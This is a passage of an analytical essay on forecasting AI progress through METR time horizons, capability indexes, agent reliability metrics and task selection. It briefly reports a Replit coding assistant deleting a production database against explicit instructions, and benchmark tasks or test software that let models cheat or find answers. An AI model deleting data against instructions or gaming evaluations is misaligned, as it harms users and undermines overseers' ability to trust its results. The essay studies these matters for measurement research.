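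Forecasters who care about one kind of work can use a narrower index. Epoch AI publishes separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they were released. They found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the current scale. Epoch AI estimates that the rate has been 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

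To express this in more familiar terms, they matched capability scores to METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's own estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extending the line by three years gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, which the paper converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These have to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours but only 11 weeks of 168 hours. A horizon of 17 weeks of 168 hours needs a score of 4.5 and is equivalent to more than a year of working time.

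The early part of the projection has held up. Tracing the line back from 4.4 gives a horizon of about five and a half hours in late November 2025 and a little over eight hours in early February 2026. METR estimated horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which were released at those times, and each estimate's margin of error includes the projected value.

The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026 is slightly shorter than the roughly four months implied by the formula. If horizons kept doubling at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach about 34 weeks by October 2028, just above the top of the interval. Doubling every seven months, the rate METR first published, would bring them to less than two weeks, below the bottom of the interval. The interval is wide, but it doesn't cover all the horizons implied by the rates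 that forecasters have drawn from METR's data.

Ho and colleagues also checked how a similar forecast would have done in the past. A trend line extended from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were about to appear.

### Detecting an acceleration

A common scale should also make it easier to notice if progress speeds up, for instance because AI has begun to automate AI research. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which capability suddenly began growing twice as fast while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. Their method fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and flags an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected the change within two to three months. But it also flagged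 an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a flag is mainly a reason to investigate.

On real data, the method put a breakpoint in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same acceleration and cites as supporting evidence METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024.

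Lewis doubts that the time horizons are independent support for an acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which those models were strongest. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier benchmarks. METR's suite has a similar shift from very short tasks to longer ones that probably also separate models more sharply. A change of tests could therefore have produced a bend in both trends. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would also fit it. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to run models from before and after 2024 on the same broad set of tasks.

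### BRIDGE: human time from model results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) apply item response theory to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. They estimate each task's difficulty and slope from records of which models passed it. Across METR's 170 tasks, the logarithm of the time people needed rises in a nearly straight line with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. They can use that line to estimate how long people would take on a task nobody has timed.

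The estimates were tested on Cybench, a set of security challenges with known human solving times. For 92% of the tasks that at least one model had solved, the estimate was between half and twice the actual time. The other tasks were excluded because their difficulty estimates are unreliable.

The best models of late 2025 had a 50% horizon of about two hours by this method, and it had doubled roughly every six months. The 80% horizon was about 40 minutes overall but differed by benchmark:

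| Tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| GDPval (office and professional work) | 20 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 44 minutes |
| METR's suite | 54 minutes |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 1.1 hours |

GDPval's slopes are much flatter than those of METR's tasks, so a model's ability has to exceed a task's difficulty by more before it succeeds 80% of the time. The GDPval figure also depends on a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the work without seeing an expert's answer. The 54-minute figure for METR's suite is a prediction, because the newest model with METR results in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

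Liu and colleagues regard their doubling time as independent confirmation of METR's, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's human completion times to set their scale. The two methods also give different time horizons. METR estimates about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, more than twice the BRIDGE estimate. Rankings differ too. Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the two used different sets of benchmarks.

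Ability and reliability can also diverge within BRIDGE. At the 80% level, o3 had a shorter horizon than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may help more with tasks a model can only sometimes do than with tasks it should nearly always get right.

### From ability to a failure rate

The index measures a model's capability, not its failure rate. At an index score of 150, GPT-5 failed 13% of the problems on OTIS Mock AIME and 75% of those on FrontierMath. Calculating a failure rate requires choosing a set of tasks, finding its difficulty and slope, and putting them into the formula with the model's capability. Epoch AI publishes curves that relate index score to performance on individual benchmarks. A company could make one for its own work by running several models with known index scores on a sample of its tasks.

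A benchmark's slope matters as much as a model's ability. Ten more index points multiply the odds of success by about 8 on a benchmark like ARC-AGI but only by 2.2 on one like WeirdML. Where failures are already rare, the same improvement would cut the failure rate to about an eighth of its earlier level on the first benchmark and to a little under half on the second.

Even when the curve is right, a particular model can be far from it. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking both have an index score of 138.07, but Grok 3 failed 44% of the OTIS Mock AIME problems and Claude failed 64%. The basic formula also leaves out the error floor, a failure rate that remains however easy the task is. A forecaster has to measure that floor separately, on tasks the model should almost always get right.

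## The case that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy

Time horizons and capability indexes are based on the share of tasks a system completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this share leaves out much of what matters about an agent's failures. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may fail on the same 10% every time or on a different 10% each time. It may or may not warn the user. Slightly different wording in the instructions might have changed the result, and a failure can be anything from a badly formatted answer to a deleted database.

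In July 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. In 2024 New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Rabanser and colleagues look for a remedy in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, where engineers assess how often a part fails separately from how much harm the failure does.

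They find that accuracy, the share of tasks completed, has risen much faster than a combined score for these other qualities. They call this score reliability, but an agent that fails most tasks can still score well if it fails the same ones each time and reports the failures.

### What the twelve metrics measure

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Four of them concern consistency. Outcome consistency compares repeated attempts at the same task, and its corrected formula is:

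outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Two trajectory metrics compare the agent's actions across runs, one by how often each type occurs and the other by their order. Resource consistency falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs.

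The three robustness metrics divide accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy. For reworded instructions:

prompt robustness = accuracy after rewording / original accuracy (at most 1)

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, as does one whose accuracy drops from 40% to 30%. Fault robustness is the same ratio measured under simulated tool failures, and environment robustness is measured under changes such as renamed data fields or a different date format.

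For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration sorts the attempts into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − confidence_b|

Group b contains n_b of the N attempts. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score improves with both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

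The two safety metrics are compliance, the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule, and harm severity, which scores lower when violations are worse. GPT-4o judges both. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, and the violations averaged 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the most severe. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

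Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 30 of the 50 attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern of results | Always completes 6 tasks, never the other 4 | Completes every task 3 times out of 5 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Stated confidence | 95% on the 6 tasks, 10% on the 4 | 80% on every task |
| Calibration | 0.93 | 0.80 |
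| Accuracy after rewording | 54% | 42% |
| Prompt robustness | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A manager could give people the four tasks that Agent A always fails and leave the rest to the agent. Agent B can fail on any task, and its confidence ratings don't help to find the failures. If it gave 60% confidence on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the ratings would still be useless for finding failures, so discrimination needs its own metric.

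However, Agent B can be more useful when results are easy to check. With three tries at each task, it would complete 94% of them, while Agent A would stay at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency can be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool, and suggest that users weight the metrics to suit their needs.

### The preprint of February 2026

The preprint tests 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and the study used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

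Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o reworded each task five times to imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs added simulated faults or changed the format of data and tools. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say the study took 500 benchmark runs. They chose their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

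Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. The reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. Newer models were better calibrated, but discrimination improved on τ-bench and mostly got worse on GAIA. Rewording lowered accuracy more than simulated technical failures did, which the authors found counterintuitive.

The fault test may have been too easy. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software picks 20% of calls for a fault but retries each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so the agent would see roughly 2% of its calls fail. Fault scores close to 1 are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with unreliable tools.

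### What the final version changed

The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models. It adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and drops some older ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, also describes a corrected consistency formula and fixes to the test software, which had let agents find GAIA's answers.

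The old formula for a single task was:

1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance of the results, which divides by the number of runs minus one. With five runs, s² equals 1.25 × p(1 − p) whenever the results differ at all, so the formula gave −0.25, which the software replaced with 0. In effect, the metric was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Tasks with four and three successes in five runs both scored 0, whereas the new formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

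Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model an early outcome consistency score of 0.538, or 14 tasks out of 26. With five runs per task, the new formula would score the same results between 0.56 and 0.70. The correction can only raise a score, so the preprint made agents look more erratic than the intended metric would have.

Across the 15 agents in the final version, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. This range is higher than the preprint's, but the formula, the models and the test software all changed, so the rise doesn't measure progress.

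The main finding still held. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, and the newer models made small gains on τ-bench. The table compares successive models using the Google results from Princeton University's *Provider* page, the OpenAI results for GPT-5.5, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Benchmark and models | Accuracy | Reliability score | Cut in failures | Cut in reliability shortfall |
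|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 50% | about 20% |
| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 37% | about 25% |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 48% | about 40% |

The last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that the newer model closed. By that measure, reliability improved almost as fast as accuracy between the two OpenAI models, although accuracy rose by 19 points and the reliability score by only 8. On GAIA, reliability clearly improved more slowly than accuracy, both in points and in share of the gap closed.

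### How much of the lag comes from the scoring

Reliability scores fall within a narrow range. The weakest of the 15 agents completes 17% of its tasks and still scores 0.69 for reliability, while the best reliability score is 0.87. A chart that runs from 0 to 1 will show a flatter line for reliability than for accuracy, which spans 63 percentage points among the same agents.

The combined score also depends on how its parts are weighted. It is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the Brier score is the only measure of predictability it uses. The Brier score therefore makes up a third of the total and outcome consistency only a ninth. Fault and environment robustness also count for a ninth each, but most models already score close to 1 on them, which leaves little room for improvement.

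On GAIA, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but consistency in the order of actions fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably drop the two trajectory metrics, which would make the gain in the combined score about 6 points instead of 4.

The score isn't fully separate from accuracy either. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Across the 15 agents, with the two benchmarks averaged, accuracy and the reliability score correlate at 0.92, and ten more points of accuracy go with about 2.6 more points of reliability. So reliability could depend almost entirely on accuracy and still rise more slowly.

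The correlation is weaker on GAIA alone, at 0.76, so individual agents can deviate more from the trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro and another agent both score 0.82 on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, although Gemini's accuracy is 76.2% and the other agent completes only 25.7% of the tasks.

Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a trend, and one of them has just 26 tasks. The final τ-bench accuracies of the Google and OpenAI models in the table are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests three runs per task. If so, GPT-5.5 has a higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.2 (0.829 against 0.795) because all its runs agreed on 21 tasks instead of 20. The dashboard still gives τ-bench the same weight as GAIA. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, and the authors warn that other scaffolds could produce different profiles.

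In their post, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line through the preprint's results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe it, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Suppose a score rises from 0.85 to 0.90 in a year. On a straight line, it reaches 1.00 two years later. If the shortfall instead shrinks by a third every year, the score is 0.96 at that point and takes almost four more years to reach 0.99. Two years of data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

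### The claim that robustness follows from accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, so robustness needs little separate attention. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question came in 24 variants, which combined rewordings, different numbers of worked examples, random characters and two settings for the model's randomness. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24.

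Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, the models' accuracy was 95 to 97% and their robustness was 81 to 94%. If every review had been equally hard and errors had fallen at random, robustness would have been only 33 to 54%. The pattern was similar on ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables, where the correlation between accuracy and robustness was 0.91.

Beating that chance level is less impressive than it looks, because real questions vary in difficulty. A model that always answers the same 60% of questions correctly, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, would be perfectly robust by this definition, while the chance level would be close to zero. On one ToRR dataset, the model with the lowest accuracy, 4%, has the highest robustness, presumably because it fails consistently.

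Models with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model is robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Even on IMDB, a task that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would call mastered, a robustness of 81% means that the model changes its answer at least once across the 24 variants for about one review in five.

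The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rabanser and colleagues write that robustness is largely unrelated to difficulty on GAIA, except for prompt robustness, the kind closest to what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested. The papers also measure different things. Strict agreement across 24 variants is high when a dataset is easy, and most of the 92.4% probably reflects the gap between easy and hard datasets. The Princeton ratio divides out ordinary accuracy and compares agents on the same tasks. On GAIA, accuracy accounts for only about 17% of the variance in prompt robustness between the 15 agents.

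Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test closed models or tool use, so their result may not carry over to agents, especially on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 10 models, found that frontier models had the highest rates of what it calls meltdown, up to 19%. It attributes these meltdowns to ambitious multi-step strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. More capable models may therefore get far enough into a task to fail in ways that weaker models do not.

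### How to tell one trend from two

Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. For high-stakes autonomous work, they would stop worrying about how agents fail only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Better data could show how much reliability adds to accuracy below that level.

A direct test would keep the tasks, the scaffold and the weights fixed. Researchers would use older models to estimate the value of each reliability metric at a given accuracy, then check whether newer models match those predictions. If they do, forecasters can derive reliability from accuracy. If newer models repeatedly fall below the predictions, reliability follows a separate, slower trend.

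Discrimination is the best candidate so far for a gap between reliability and accuracy. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and calibration from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence ratings match its overall success rate more closely, but they are much less useful for finding its failures.

Running the same test on tasks that agents have nearly mastered would address the claim of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Outcome consistency can't settle the claim on such tasks, because its average over tasks is never below (2 × accuracy − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy alone pushes the metric towards 1. Prompt robustness, discrimination and harm severity can vary more. If rewording prompts made no difference at 99% accuracy, the claim about robustness would hold for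 agents as well. If agents still gave no warning before failing in the remaining 1% of cases, or those failures were as harmful as before, users would need to track these qualities separately from accuracy even on mastered tasks.

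## How much the trend depends on which tasks are chosen

In January 2026 METR changed the tasks behind its chart and measured some of the same models again, so readers can check how much of the trend came from the tasks. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 had their definition changed, 13 had their human completion time changed, and 13 had both changed. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, faulty marking or tasks that a model could easily cheat on.

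METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to their scaffold, and some had never been near the frontier.

| Model | Horizon on old suite (minutes) | Horizon on new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
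| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the horizons of the oldest models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 91 times on the new one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised the rate from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8.

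The models had not changed, so most of the difference is a composition effect, like the one in the decomposition of a headline score. However, the two fits also use slightly different sets of models. The new suite shortened the doubling time by 21%, more than twice the largest change ErnestScribbler got by varying the human times.

### New tasks or new test software

At the same time, METR switched from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It ran three models in both programs on both suites, so the effects of the two changes can be roughly separated. The horizons are in minutes.

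| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria, the old software, and by 53% in Inspect, the new software. Switching to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The tasks therefore had the larger effect on o3, whichever change is made first. It is less clear which change mattered more for GPT-4o, because either one alone cut its horizon by about a third. Both together cut it by nearly half.

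The March 2023 version of GPT-4 provides the cleanest comparison. METR ran it on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the switch to Inspect did not contribute to its 35% drop. The drop can only be due to the change in tasks and chance differences between runs.

### Why overlapping tasks make the intervals misleading

The 95% interval for the old doubling time runs from 129 to 211 days, and the new estimate of 131 days is just inside it. But that interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the original 170. Estimates that share most of their tasks should be closer together than estimates from entirely different tasks, so a change can fall within the interval and still be larger than expected.

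A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose the trend estimate were a plain average over tasks, with a variance of σ² for each task's contribution. Then:

variance of the difference = σ² × (1/170 + 1/228 − 2 × 155 / (170 × 228))

The last term accounts for the shared tasks, which push both estimates in the same direction. The variance of the difference is 0.0023σ², compared with 0.0059σ² for the old estimate alone, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 times that of the old estimate. If the two suites had no tasks in common, it would be 1.3 times.

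On that basis, the change from 165 to 131 days is about three standard errors, or about two if all 53 updated tasks count as new. The calculation ignores task families and the different sets of models, but it suggests that chance does not fully explain the change. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

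A better method would resample the tasks in both suites together, so that a shared task always appears in both or in neither, and record the difference in doubling time for each sample. METR has published the data for both suites, so outsiders could do this.

### Where the line starts

The doubling time also depends on how far back the trend line starts. The next table gives the doubling time for three start dates on each suite. Its last column extends each line two years from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

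| Start of fit | Old doubling time | Two-year growth | New doubling time | Two-year growth | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 21-fold | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 104-fold | 89 days | about 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

The choice of start date changes the forecast more than twentyfold, from 70 hours (less than two working weeks) to 1,600 hours (most of a working year). The interval for Opus 4.5's own horizon covers only a factor of about four.

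The trend line from 2019 appears unaffected by the change of task suite, partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old time horizons when it fitted the new line.

Choosing a start date for the trend also means choosing tasks, because different tasks determine the horizons of early and late models. GPT-2's horizon, for example, depends on tasks that take a few seconds. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. As Lewis argued, a bend in the trend line can therefore come from the choice of tasks.

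Published forecasts don't always account for the choice of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to horizons of a workday, a week, a month and a year, using fits from 2019 and 2023. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times. As the paper acknowledges, the bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, so the range of dates for reaching each horizon is too narrow.

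In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the 2023 and 2024 figures and implies roughly hundredfold growth in two years. It supports a later start date, but the task suite had changed again, so the comparison with January reflects both new models and new tasks.

### Why equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In their re-analysis of October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit:

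log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a system's ability, t is human time, and f is a curve that converts human time to AI difficulty. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow f to bend but never fall. All systems share the same f because it describes the tasks.

The fuller model treats each task's difficulty as the value on this curve plus two random deviations, one for the task's family and one for the task itself. It also accounts for repeated runs tending to agree. If runs were independent, the standard model would predict identical results across all runs for about 60% of system-task pairs. The actual share is 83%, so repeated runs add less information than independent runs would.

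The fitted curve is close to a straight line apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less extra ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty rose only a fifth as fast as usual over some range, a gain in ability that would normally double the horizon would multiply it by 32 (five doublings) within that range.

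Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by repeatedly fitting their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both models did better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes the latest horizons.

The flat stretch, where success barely changes with task length, matters most for trend lines that start in 2023, because GPT-4's horizon is inside it. The 50% point is hard to locate there, which may be one reason the two GPT-4 estimates fell so far in January.

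When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α on a suitable scale, instead of horizons in minutes, they got almost the same steady rise as on METR's chart (R² = 0.996). So the straight line summarizes growing ability on these tasks well, even where it is a poor guide to the length of task a system can do. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, the limit of the January suite. A second flat stretch there would inflate horizons as the first one did, and a steep stretch could make them stall even though ability kept growing.

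### Growth rates in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to nine existing benchmarks. Most of them publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR used the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were always within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%.

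Science questions, competition mathematics and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. At one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold gap (5.6 doublings) equals just under two years of growth. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, although it had to be measured differently. No domain measured showed growth that was clearly slower than exponential.

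Two studies of cybersecurity tasks also found fast growth. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate three months earlier was 8 months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but this check doesn't vary the tasks, and only six of them take eight hours or more. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

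The trend in the other study, by the research firm Lyptus, also depends on the start date, as it does in METR's data. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on Lyptus's tasks and about 12 hours on METR's.

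In some domains, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR found little relation between the length of a video and a model's success in answering questions about it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, reports that 76% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for agents. Of the tasks that are easy for people, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. In an extreme case, making coffee in the real world, METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes.

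Doubling times are also misleading when difficulty rises little with task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate the answers of 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with about 2.0 on METR's suite.

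Their doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's, yet the average failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain in log-odds of roughly 0.35 a year. On METR's suite, there are 2.8 doublings a year and each adds 0.6 to the log-odds, for a gain of about 1.7 a year. Models were therefore improving nearly five times as fast on METR's tasks, despite the longer doubling time.

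METR's domain study excluded benchmarks on which most models' log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 per doubling of task length. On the job tasks, the drop is about 0.08 per doubling, so by METR's rule these tasks would have no meaningful horizon. For work of this kind, a forecaster should extrapolate the success rate instead of the horizon.

### How benchmark builders select tasks

Most benchmark builders want tasks that a program can grade, and this probably inflates both the level and the growth of measured ability. As METR points out, AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on anything a program can grade. Models therefore get more practice on work that resembles the tests than on other work.

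METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on such work, but showing slower growth would require results from several generations of models. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on tidy and messy tasks, but a program scored both kinds.

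Because of cost, benchmarks tend to use tasks that one person can finish alone in a few hours. This probably raises the measured level, since month-long projects usually involve colleagues and feedback from a manager. Cost is also why many long tasks have only estimated human times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, because an upward error makes a task more likely to rank among the longest.

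These overestimates raise the horizons of the newest models most. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% but has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. Even a 40% cut would lengthen the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 only slightly, from 4.7 to 5.2 months.

Benchmark builders also look for tasks that models can't do yet. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models may be able to do in one or two years. This lowers the scores of current models and makes later growth look faster. Builders have little reason to include tasks that will remain out of reach for ten years, because every model would score zero on them. Benchmarks are therefore likely to leave out the domains where progress is slowest.

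The effect is stronger if a benchmark builder tests each task on a particular model and keeps the ones that model fails. Some of those failures are due to bad luck or gaps peculiar to that model, so a later model with the same general ability would do better on the selected tasks, and the chart would show progress where there was none. By contrast, puzzles designed to be hard for AI but easy for people make models look weaker than they are at ordinary work.

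A few tasks can greatly change a horizon estimate near the top of a suite's range. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done well on a handful of machine-learning research problems among them. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved its scores, because removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper and moves the 50% point to shorter tasks.

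METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimate of a model's time horizon, often amounting to a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowers the estimated 50% horizon by up to 35%.

### An experiment to separate selection from progress

Growth has so far stayed fast when the tasks change, with doubling times under a year on both METR suites and in almost every other domain where researchers have found a meaningful horizon. Self-driving is the main exception. The rate of growth is much less certain. Replacing part of one suite shortened METR's doubling time by a fifth, and moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves it. Horizon length on one kind of work is also a poor predictor of horizon length on another.

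A better estimate of the rate would need tasks that nobody chose with AI in mind. Researchers could define a population of work, such as all the software jobs that a group of firms completed in one year, and draw tasks from it at random, regardless of whether models can do them or a program can mark them. Experts would mark the results that a program can't mark, without knowing which system did the work. Researchers would also time people on a random sample of the long tasks, to reveal errors in the estimates of how long those tasks take.

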